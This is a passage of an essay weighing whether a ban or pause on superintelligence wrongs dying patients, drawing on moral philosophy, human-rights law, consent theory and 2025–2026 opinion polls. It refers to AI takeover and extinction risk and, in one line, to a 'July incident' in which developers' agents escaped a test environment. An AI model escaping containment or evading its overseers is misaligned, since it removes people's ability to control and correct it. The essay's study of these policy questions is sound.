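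The officer must also let the driver through once someone has moved the injured man, and she must not close a side road where nobody is lying. A halt that covered harmless software for reading X-rays, or that continued long after researchers had learned to control superintelligence, would be like blocking a rescuer who endangered no one. Barnett's comparison with the surgeon would then be fair, and the halt would have wronged the patients who died.

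### Deaths that a state allows

Sunstein and another legal scholar, Adrian Vermeule, have argued that governments cannot excuse themselves by saying that they only allowed a death. Their example, as Hosein presents it, is capital punishment. If each execution would deter 18 murders, a state that refuses to execute anyone has knowingly chosen a set of policies on murder under which more people die. Sunstein and Vermeule say that the state is as causally involved in those deaths as it would be in an execution. They add that the state, unlike a private person, has a responsibility to protect its citizens' lives.

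If they are right, a government must give the same weight to deaths from disease under a ban and deaths from AI without one. That helps Barnett's argument, because the patients' deaths count in full. But it also means a government that lets companies build superintelligence cannot blame them if it goes wrong. For governments, the choice between allowing and halting development would depend on how many deaths each would lead to.

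Hosein replies that this confuses the distinction between doing and allowing harm with the distinction between acting and failing to act. A state has to do a great deal to avoid mistreating innocent people, such as running courts and supervising prison guards. Even so, jailing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a crime. Similarly, the driver who refuses to run over the injured man could have saved five people, but he did not kill them. The same reply weakens one argument against a ban, because the fact that passing a law is an action does not show that the law does harm rather than allowing it.

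Hosein also denies that the state's duty to protect people changes the balance. The duty gives the state an extra reason to help each citizen, but also an extra reason not to harm them. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, in which a father poisons his son for the insurance money and the mother, who has her own policy, withholds the antidote. Both parents have a special duty to protect the boy and both are guilty, but the father still seems worse.

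This is convincing about executions, but a ban on AI is closer to another case Hosein discusses. A man is ready to parry an attacker's blows with a cricket bat, but somebody ties his hands, and the attacker breaks his legs. Whoever tied his hands seems to share the blame. States similarly restrain people whenever they limit self-help. A mother who believes that her child is being abused by his father is not allowed to rescue him herself and must go to the authorities, who may be too slow.

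Hosein thinks the state wrongs nobody by imposing such limits, because they make each citizen safer overall, which makes the risks fair. A ban on AI could meet that test for most people, who would give up some chance of an early cure in return for protection against a catastrophe. It's harder to see how it could do so for a woman who will die before the ban ends. The argument that the ban was in her interest before anyone knew who would fall ill might work for a law that had been in place since her childhood, but not for one that a government adopts when she is already in hospital.

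### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that a strict rule against doing harm would forbid almost everything, because ordinary acts have enormous and unpredictable effects over the centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument. A woman who drives to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds, which in time changes who is born. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents that would not have happened otherwise. A long halt to AI would also change who is born.

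Her trip will also prevent some deaths. Suppose in the long run it causes a thousand and prevents a thousand. If all deaths count equally, they cancel out and she can buy her milk. But if the deaths she causes count five times as much as the deaths she prevents, the trip is as bad as leaving 4,000 people to die, so she ought to stay at home and do as little as possible. A government that accepted this weighting could neither build superintelligence nor enforce a ban on it, since both would change the lives of everyone who came afterwards.

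Charlotte Unruh replies that the special rule against doing harm does not apply to an act that, judged beforehand, raises nobody's risk of harm. Nobody can say that a trip to the shops makes any particular person more likely to die in 2300, so the woman is free to go. Hosein's point about intervening choices covers some other cases. If a man accidentally trips a traveller at an airport, and she misses her flight and is murdered while waiting for the next one, it is the murderer who killed her, not the man who tripped her.

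Under Unruh's reply, the rule permits ordinary life but still applies to AI developers, because people can already foresee that a launch might kill them. Whether the rule also restricts a government that bans AI depends on whether the baseline for harm is progress as usual or a world without superintelligence.

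## The human right to benefit from science

Whether a ban on AI takes anything from patients depends on what they were entitled to. Philosophers disagree about that, but most governments have accepted that people are entitled to share in the benefits of science. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15(1)(b) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which unlike the Declaration is a treaty, contains the right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".

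The Covenant came into force in 1976 and binds only the states that have ratified it. More than 170 have, including China. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so neither an act of Congress nor the court order sought by the plaintiffs in San Francisco could breach it. Companies are not parties to the Covenant, so a laboratory that stops its own research breaches no duty to patients under it.

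The fullest official account of the right is the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). The Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors how states carry out the Covenant. Its general comments do not bind states, and Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann argue in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the influence of this one depends on its legitimacy.

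States have to respect, protect and fulfil the right. A government fails to respect it by censoring a virologist's results, fails to protect it by letting a hospital experiment on patients without their permission, and fails to fulfil it by never paying for vaccines in remote villages. A ban on AI research would come under the duty to respect, which is a duty not to interfere, so someone who objects to the ban doesn't have to show that anybody owed them AI.

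The French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Universal Declaration refer to *participating* in scientific progress, where the English version uses "share". The Committee concludes that people have a right to do science and to take part in decisions about its direction, as well as to receive its products.

### From existing treatments to future ones

The right is easiest to apply to a treatment that doctors already know how to give. In 2000 Costa Rica's constitutional judges struck down the decree that had allowed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), because some embryos die in the process. Some couples had to stop treatment and others went abroad. Eighteen people took the state to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled in their favour in *Case of Artavia Murillo et al. (“In vitro fertilization”) v. Costa Rica* (2012).

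The judges applied the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty. They held that its rights to private life and to found a family include benefiting from scientific progress, so a state may not restrict reproductive medicine disproportionately. The ban placed a severe burden on infertile couples and did little for embryos. Even in natural reproduction, an expert told the court, no more than two or three of every ten embryos survive to birth. The court ordered Costa Rica to lift the ban and offer IVF through its public health system.

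The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not require the couples to prove that IVF would have given them children. It treated their loss as the loss of a choice between treatments, and that reasoning would help a patient who cannot prove that AI would have cured her. But the court also said that the case was not about a right to IVF as such. Clinics had been ready to provide IVF, whereas a ban on AI would mostly hold back treatments that nobody has invented.

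Experimental drugs lie in between, because they exist but may not work. An American group of terminally ill patients and their supporters wanted access to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human testing, which usually involves 20 to 80 people. They complained that full testing took nearly seven years for the average drug and amounted to a "death sentence". They relied on the US Constitution and won before a panel of judges in 2006, but the full United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against them by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

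One of the patients' arguments relied on a long-standing rule in American law that it is a wrong to intentionally prevent someone from giving another person necessary aid. This argument closely resembled Barnett's comparison with a gunman who stops a surgeon. The majority replied that nobody could call an untested drug necessary, since only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. They also distinguished a right to refuse treatment from a right to obtain a potentially harmful product, and left elected politicians and the drug regulator to balance risk against access.

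The dissenting judges accused the majority of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes". They thought people have a basic right to try to save their own lives, and that courts should recognise it before asking whether the government has a good enough reason to limit it. Even if they were right, the principle would be harder to apply to AI, because a patient who takes an untested drug mainly endangers herself, while one who wants superintelligence built quickly is asking everyone else to share the risk. The majority's decision also gives little support to a halt, because it rested on whether American history and tradition supported the right, not on what is fair to the dying.

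An Italian couple came closest to making the cost-of-delay argument in a legal claim. The woman, S.C., carried a hereditary disorder that causes painful bone deformities. After IVF in 2009, she and her partner had nine frozen embryos that had the disorder or that the clinic could not test for it. The couple wanted to donate them to research, but Italian law banned research on human embryos. They complained to the UN committee that the ban slowed the search for a cure and so violated their right to benefit from science.

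In their *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2019), the experts refused to consider this complaint on its merits because the couple had not shown that the ban affected them personally. They called the benefit speculative. They would have heard the complaint if the couple had shown "a probable, or at least a reasonable, link" between donating these embryos and better treatment for themselves. It was not clear that anyone would have used the embryos to study S.C.'s disorder.

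The couple had also argued that the ban violated the freedom of research. This argument failed as well, because the experts do not review laws in the abstract and neither partner planned to do research. An AI researcher whose project became illegal would be much better placed to bring such a case than a patient hoping for a cure.

The couple did win on consent. When S.C. refused to have another embryo placed in her womb, the clinic threatened to sue her, and she gave in and later miscarried. UN News (2019) reported the Committee's finding that Italy had violated her right to health. The complaint about research failed for lack of evidence, so the decision doesn't show that the Committee ranks consent above faster cures. A patient challenging an AI ban would probably fail for the same reason if she had only general forecasts that AI would transform medicine. She would be in a stronger position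 if a trial showed that an existing AI system had found a promising drug for her illness, and the ban would stop the system from developing it further.

Governments may have a duty to develop science even where no patient can bring a case. The Committee says the right requires that "scientific progress is actually taking place", and that states should invest in research and give priority to health, food and other basic needs. Its example of drug research also fits AI. International treaties against illegal drugs have hindered research on cannabis and other substances, despite credible evidence that cannabis helps with some kinds of epilepsy. The Committee holds that a ban on such research limits the right to science and that states must justify it.

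So the right covers benefits that do not exist yet. It doesn't require states to provide them by a particular date, because states may realise the right gradually, within their resources, and have wide discretion over how. A government that ended all medical research would clearly violate it, but one that closed the fastest route to new medicines and spent more on the others might not. Barnett would object that general AI is so much faster than the alternatives that no amount of ordinary research could replace it, which may be true but is again a forecast.

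### Protection from the risks of science

The same right also protects people from harm caused by science. The Committee says states should take precautions, even without full scientific certainty, against harm that threatens human life or health, is "serious and effectively irreversible", or is unfair to present or future generations. Extinction would count as such harm under almost any interpretation.

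The Committee counts harm as unacceptable if it is imposed "without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected". This is close to the complaint that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, but it requires only that people's rights be adequately considered, not that they give permission. Where experts and the public disagree, the Committee wants an informed public debate to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and it gives no individual a veto.

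It sets a higher standard in two situations. People who take part in experiments must give free and informed consent. Indigenous peoples are entitled to genuine consultation, aimed at getting their consent, whenever research or science policy affects them. Taken literally, the second requirement covers both a launch of superintelligence and a ban on it, since either would affect every indigenous community on Earth.

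Precaution could also count against a ban. The Committee applies the principle to any "action or policy" that may cause unacceptable harm, which would include a ban that threatened lives by delaying cures. Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong precaution. The Committee tries to avoid this problem by adding that precaution should not prevent scientific progress that is beneficial for humanity, but that doesn't help when people disagree about whether the progress would be beneficial.

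In its few paragraphs on AI, the Committee expects large gains in productivity and worries about unemployment and discrimination. It wants international regulation because separate national rules would leave gaps, and it urges states to make agreements that prevent the most acute dangers from technology, such as AI-controlled weapons. It wrote this in 2020 and did not discuss superintelligence. But a government that signed a treaty to pause AI could reasonably say that it was fulfilling its duties under the right to science as well as limiting that right.

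### When a state may limit the right

Article 4 of the Covenant allows states to limit the right, but the Committee interprets it as requiring any limit to pass five tests.

1. It has a basis in law.
2. It promotes "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It is compatible with the nature of the right, so the state still carries out its minimum duties, such as giving people access to the applications of science that are critical to their health.
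4. No less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same aim.
5. Its burdens do not outweigh its benefits.

A state that limits the right to benefit from science must show that the limit is justified. The burden is especially strict when the state restricts the content of research rather than regulating product safety or the treatment of research subjects.

The nearest precedent for a dispute about AI is the one over *heritable genome editing*, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. An international group of scientists and ethicists then proposed a worldwide moratorium on using the technique to make babies.

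The legal scholar Boggio, in *Germline ban and human-rights law*, questioned whether the moratorium on germline editing was compatible with human rights. He doubted that it would promote the general welfare, because clinical research might prevent inherited diseases, and preferred rules on transparency and accountability. *The Human Right to Science and the Regulation of Human Germline Engineering* likewise recommends "shared governance rather than tech-locked prohibitions". Boggio and Romano (2025), in *Rights-Based Reforms of the Governance of Human Heritable Gene Editing*, acknowledge that the international consensus is against even clinical research, but consider the legal question unsettled.

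Macintosh, in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, adds that a moratorium might encourage countries to ban heritable genome editing or postpone it indefinitely, and might discourage the basic research that could make it safe. Bostrom and others have also made this practical objection about AI. Macintosh also fears that a moratorium would lead countries to adopt or keep laws that stigmatise children with edited genes.

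Supporters of restraint also appeal to human rights. Andorno, Baylis and colleagues argue in *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) that going ahead with such editing would abandon the restraint urged in a UN declaration on the human genome and required by the laws of more than 50 countries. Andorno and Yamin complain in *The Right to Design Babies* (2019) that the current debate often overlooks how much people have already deliberated about such changes. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe goes further and defends keeping the ban on pregnancies with edited embryos even if the technique becomes safe and effective.

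Such a ban is harder to defend under Article 4 than a pause for safety, because it must serve an aim that safety research could never satisfy. Supporters might appeal to equality, or to the interests of children who cannot agree to the changes. Elmore and De Simone take a similar view of AI, setting further conditions for restarting development even after researchers have solved alignment. Their reasons may be good, but a state that adopted those conditions would have to explain how each one promotes the general welfare.

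*Heritable human genome editing*, an essay on the philosophy of the dispute, finds the permissive position closer to the general spirit of human rights law. But it argues that this position could undermine the fragile basis of human rights, and that the language of rights obscures the dispute's existential stakes. A similar difficulty arises with AI, because a legal complaint needs a victim. The victims of a halt would be patients alive now, while most of the people whom extinction would prevent from living could never bring a case. The Committee's reference to future generations only slightly offsets this.

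The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos, so a moratorium on gene editing deprives them of little. Superintelligence might treat diseases that have no other treatment, so a halt could impose a far heavier burden. Superintelligence would also be far more dangerous, since it might kill everyone if its launch went wrong, whereas a failed edit harms a child and perhaps its descendants.

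The other difference is that scientists can study edited embryos in a dish without starting a pregnancy, so a moratorium can prohibit such pregnancies and still allow the research. AI developers learn what a more powerful system can do largely by building it, and the July incident showed that their agents can escape from a test environment. The Committee applies precaution more readily to the uses of science than to research itself, and a large training run is hard to classify as one or the other.

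### Testing a ban on superintelligence

If the French parliament banned anyone in France from training a superintelligent system, the ban would have to satisfy Article 4 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, because France is a party to it.

An act of parliament gives a restriction on AI a basis in law, but developers also need to know what it forbids. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights criticised the Costa Rican ruling because people could not tell whether it outlawed IVF completely. A French law against "superintelligence" would have the same fault, since nobody knows in advance which training run will produce it. A limit on computing power, such as the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, would be much clearer, though it would also cover many harmless systems.

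Preventing extinction obviously serves the general welfare, while shielding a French AI company from foreign competitors would not. The government would need evidence of danger, but it could act as a precaution without being certain. Warnings from experts such as Christiano should be enough to show that the fear is reasonable.

France could probably meet its minimum duties under this right by exempting medical software and continuing to fund medical research. It would have more trouble defending a ban on research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues also want, because the ban would restrict what scientists may study and how they may think about it. France would have to show that without the ban, better algorithms would soon make the limit on computing power useless.

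*Less restrictive measures.* A judge would ask why France did not instead require outside inspections, as Amodei suggests, or a pause just before launch, as Bostrom does. The ban goes too far if inspectors can recognise a dangerous system in time. Otherwise, inspections would not achieve the aim, and France need not prefer them. The Committee also presumes that states may not take backward steps on this right, and accepts exceptions only for as long as they are necessary. A ban that expired after five years unless parliament renewed it would therefore be easier to justify than one with no end date.

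*Burdens and benefits.* At this step the judge would consider the whole cost-of-delay argument, and France would bear the burden of proof. This fits Barnett's view that anyone who restricts invention should have to justify it. But the Covenant has no rule for weighing a death from disease against a death from AI, or for deciding whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The judge would have to decide both questions, and the answer to the second greatly affects how much a delay must reduce the risk to be justified. The American judges in the Abigail Alliance case and Italy's Constitutional Court, which heard the couple's case before the UN experts did, both left such choices to legislatures.

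If France imposed a ban alone and the leading American and Chinese laboratories carried on, the ban would barely reduce the danger to people in France. It would not delay their cures much either, because they could import them. The ban might then fail the test in Article 4 because it achieved too little, even though it caused few deaths. A treaty that bound every major developer could do far more good and far more harm, so whether it passed would depend on how large the risk was. France might therefore have to repeal its own ban but be free to join a worldwide one with the same wording.

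## Whose consent would a halt need?

The taxi driver in Häggström's 2025 paper has only three passengers, so he can ask them all before he jumps the opening bridge, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman would have to ask eight billion people. Häggström doubts that the rule of informed consent, which was made for hospitals, extends to a case that large, although risking people's lives without their consent seems immoral at first glance.

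After a doctor explains an operation and its risks, a patient can refuse it without affecting anyone else's treatment. One person can't refuse a large engineering project without affecting others. Häggström's closest comparison is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and he cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on whether people could consent to it. Either each person on Earth can veto the project, or some people will have to live with it against their will.

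Giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, and Häggström points out that such a rule would have stopped the technological progress behind today's wealth. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't suit projects on this scale, and he asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent".

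He thinks AI companies would need this even if their systems were safe, because success would upend the labour market and transform society. Getting it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he saw neither. A year later there were small signs that AI risk was becoming an election issue. Senator Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Common Dreams reported that William Lawrence, who wants a pause, had won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres. But people who vote against a nearby data centre aren't necessarily taking a position on superintelligence.

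Häggström wrote about the consent that builders need. Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument can fairly ask him to apply the same test to a halt.

### A veto for everyone

If everyone had a veto, one person afraid of superintelligence could forbid its development, and one dying patient could forbid a halt. Neither course has unanimous consent or ever will, so the two are equal by this standard, as in the strong conclusion of the cost-of-delay argument.

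Either someone builds superintelligence in the next ten years or nobody does, so nobody can obey a consent rule that forbids both. Both options do fail such a rule, but so would almost every public decision. It would forbid a new motorway because some residents hate the noise, and forbid leaving it unbuilt because others hate the traffic jams.

The veto works only if one course counts as the default and needs no permission. The taxi passengers can refuse the jump because everyone accepts that the car will otherwise wait at the bridge. With AI, the two sides disagree about the default, so they would have to settle their dispute over baselines before they could apply the veto.

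Hansson's worry about opting out suggests a better comparison, between how people could opt out of a halt and how they could opt out of superintelligence. Someone who objects to superintelligence has nowhere to go that an AI takeover wouldn't reach, and no government could exempt them from extinction. If a single country bans AI research, a patient may be able to travel for treatment, as some of the Costa Rican couples did for IVF. A worldwide treaty would remove that option, but governments could still exempt medical software or give patients early access to drugs that existing AI systems have found. A halt therefore leaves dissenters more ways to opt out, though these don't help a patient whose cure depends on the systems the treaty forbids.

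### A majority of whom?

If 60% of voters want a halt, halting has a mandate that building lacks. So if a majority counts as consent, the strong conclusion fails, because consent can favour either halting or building, depending on what most voters want.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström says consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" is reasonable to ask for before anyone builds superintelligence. He sets no such condition for a halt. Suppose a solid majority means 60%, and the world splits 55 to 45 in favour of building. If only building needs 60%, the halt goes ahead although most people oppose it. If both need 60%, neither has permission, and the outcome again depends on which is the default.

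Irreversibility is a good reason to require broader consent for building advanced AI than for halting it. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitution because such changes are hard to undo. This reason is weaker the more likely a halt is to be permanent.

National votes leave out people abroad. Patients in Nairobi have no vote on whether the US Congress pauses AI or lets the companies continue, and if the companies continue, those patients share the risk of being killed. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American decision either way is a poor substitute for global consent. A treaty ratified by most governments would come closer, though some of those governments are unelected.

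Majorities can also treat minorities badly. Most voters are healthy and might vote to postpone cures they don't yet need. A reckless 51% could equally vote to gamble with the lives of the other 49%. A town may vote to close a road, but hardly anyone thinks it may vote to take a kidney from a resident who refuses. So a vote can give a government authority to act without the losing side having consented. Patients who voted against a halt could still say that it was imposed on them, and they would be owed a justification, which is all the weak conclusion requires.

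### What informed people would accept

Another standard is *hypothetical consent*, or what people would agree to if they understood the choice. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious man after a crash. They can't ask him, but almost anyone in his position would want to live.

One way to compare consent rules for AI is to use what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Imagine five people whose limits are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 50%. If each had a veto, the most cautious would forbid any risk, while a majority vote would allow a risk of up to 2%.

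Häggström declines to name his own limit, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits. If he is right, Aaronson, whose limit is 2%, should refuse. Barnett thinks extinction is very unlikely, and someone who agreed with him could have the same limit and say yes. So whether hypothetical consent favours building or halting still depends on which forecast an informed person would believe.

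Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Agreeing to one release is therefore very different from agreeing to a series. Halts have a milder version of this problem, because someone who would accept a one-year pause might not accept nine renewals.

It is also unclear who counts as informed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest. That suggests better-informed voters would be more cautious. Yet respondents who worked in AI, who know the technology but in many cases also make their living from it,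 supported unrestricted development more than any other group listed, at 52%.

Guessing what other people would accept is risky even for those who know them well. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have decided for them underestimated this reluctance. Unlike the man in the crash, most people whom AI affects are awake, so it would be better to ask them.

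### The patient's own will

Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, but surgeons normally need the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and sees in the omission "a shockingly elitist mindset". He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. They would not answer even 1%, let alone the 95% that Bostrom's models sometimes produce. One could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that paternalism, and he rejects this kind though not every kind.

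A critic in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper similarly wrote that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can help the patient by working out the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide. In practice, he expected the outcome to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the main question may be which way to nudge them. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better, and noted that most people already depend on devices they can't explain.

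The first reply is fair but incomplete. A doctor who tells a patient the survival rates hasn't operated on anyone. But if the models are only advice, they can't replace the patient's consent. Someone who uses the surgery comparison to argue that building advanced AI is no more of an imposition than halting it still has to obtain that consent.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe also mean the expected share of humanity that dies, so a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone counts the same as one that is certain to kill half of humanity. But a patient might well agree to an operation with a 50% chance of death, while no hospital would let a surgeon kill half the patients so that the others could live longer.

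Dying patients often accept large risks, but the patients in the Abigail Alliance case would each have consented to risk only their own life. Suppose a ward has ten patients, eight of them dying and two with broken legs. A new gas would probably cure the eight, but it has a 10% chance of killing everyone who breathes it. The consent of the eight doesn't entitle the hospital to release the gas while the other two are in the room. If nurses can move those two to another ward, the hospital has a good case for going ahead, and an official who stopped it would owe the eight a very good explanation.

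Nobody can be moved out of reach of the risks from superintelligence. That is the main reason why the consent of the dying, even if all of them gave it, could not authorise a launch. The same reasoning limits what a halt may cover. Healthy voters bear no risk from an AI treatment that endangers only the people who choose it, so they have no complaint about consent. Patients would have one if a halt denied them the treatment.

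### The old, the sick and the poor

People with different prospects have reason to want different launch dates. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier one, since they are more likely to die while they wait. Poor or miserable people should too, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Young, healthy and comfortable people have more reason to wait for better odds of success.

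Many writers on public policy hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as *prioritarianism*. Bostrom thinks this view shortens the best waiting time for humanity as a whole because it gives extra weight to the people with the most reason to hurry. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years of life left, on average, than people in rich countries, although the gap is narrower because poor countries have younger populations.

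Who deserves priority depends on whether being badly off means having few years left, which favors the old, or having had few years so far, which favors the young. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, unless one of them gets the only dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

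Bostrom has more trouble with the view that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On this view, the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they would otherwise probably reach, so the best launch date moves significantly later. He replies that people see little value in extra years after seventy mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. The hospital patients over 80 evidently still valued extra years.

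The case for the poor assumes that the benefits would reach them, which Bostrom does not examine in his paper. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and people who took part in the launch might gain more than others. A farmer whose village has never had a clinic could reasonably doubt that a cure from California would arrive within her lifetime, though she would share fully in the risk.

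An old man might prefer a later launch because he loves a grandchild who has decades to live even without AI. Bostrom agrees, but observes that the young often want their ageing parents and grandparents to live, and he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out. They may in a sum of everyone's welfare, but each also changes how somebody would vote. The grandfather becomes more willing to wait and the grandchild less willing, so their preferences move closer together. Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument therefore can't simply assume that the old want speed.

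Young children cannot vote or give informed consent, so their parents have to decide for them. Parents may not take every risk with a child's life that they may take with their own. A father with cancer might reasonably want advanced AI launched next year for his own sake. But on Bostrom's account his healthy six-year-old daughter has good reason to wait, and he ought to acknowledge that when he decides on her behalf.

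Häggström also complains that the models ignore people's concern for future generations. The force of this complaint depends on how strong that concern is. In the online discussion, a defender of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates and decades of rising emissions. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the plainest version of the question. His opponent answered that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now.

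The infertility example is good because nobody alive would lose any years of life, yet most people would still consider it a disaster. But the example doesn't show how much of their own lives people would give up to prevent this. Both men could be right if most people care about their descendants, but less than they care about their parents.

### Polls on slowing AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national US polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently.

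Other polls gave people a more specific choice. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a poll about speed and breakthroughs, and the Bryson Gillette survey included a question about a pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared a ban with two alternatives. The polling firm Data for Progress asked about Sanders and Casar's plan shortly after they announced it.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
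|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Americans | Should companies build AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, even if they make mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until there is proof of its safety? | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
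| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Such a ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, September 2026 | More than 1,300 US likely voters | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Some of these numbers come from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, published the Bryson Gillette survey. But pollsters without such a stake found similar views. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). When Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as quickly as possible, only 9% chose speed.

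Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a ban beat no regulation by 46 points but lost to safety standards by 45. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. Data for Progress offered its voters no milder option, so its 68% probably includes many people who would have preferred one. Americans therefore seem closer to Amodei's slower pace than to Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty.

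Americans are even further from wanting a race. Only 5% of the adults in the 2025 survey wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible, according to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. If a majority of Americans were enough, a slowdown would have a better claim to consent than full speed would, as far as polls can stand in for votes.

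Older people are more wary of AI than younger people, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's analysis would predict if people voted for their own interests. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Bryson Gillette survey, opponents of superhuman AI were older than average and its supporters younger. Households with incomes below $50,000 ranked an immediate pause second among the approaches they supported, while richer households didn't rank it in their top three. The age gap may be closing, since Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI that year.

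Bostrom doesn't expect people's stated preferences to match their interests. He notes that people may have different beliefs about the risk, care about others or misunderstand what is good for them. All of that is plausible, but consent depends on what people actually want, so someone who says a halt is being forced on the old has to explain why the old seem warier of AI than younger people. None of these pollsters reported results by health, so the polls don't show whether the sick are also warier.

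None of the pollsters reported asking whether people would accept a halt that delayed cures. The Axios poll comes closest, but its term "breakthrough" could mean a cancer drug or a better phone. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. When asked about superhuman AI, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, and 22% thought it was a bad one. The pollsters asked about these benefits separately from the pause, so respondents didn't have to choose between the two, and many may have assumed they could have both.

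A better poll would include the downsides of a halt in the question. Pollsters could tell people that a ten-year halt would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 5% but delay new treatments for cancer and dementia by ten years. They could then vary the numbers between randomly chosen groups to find where support for the halt drops sharply. They would need to ask whether respondents or their close relatives were seriously ill, and to survey enough people who say yes to compare them with the rest. They would also need to ask in countries such as India and Nigeria, because American opinion doesn't show what most people in the world think.

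If most seriously ill people still wanted the halt, defenders of the cost-of-delay argument could no longer claim to speak for them. If most rejected it, its supporters would have to admit to overruling the people with the most to lose from waiting.

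## How long a delay is worth its deaths

At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt like the one in that imagined poll. That is the most lives that could be lost because of the halt, since AI can't save people who wouldn't have died.

Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from a ten-year delay is above that ceiling. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages, perhaps to 74 million by 2035, but the decade's total would still be only about 680 million. To reach a billion, deaths would have to average 100 million a year and AI would have to prevent all of them.

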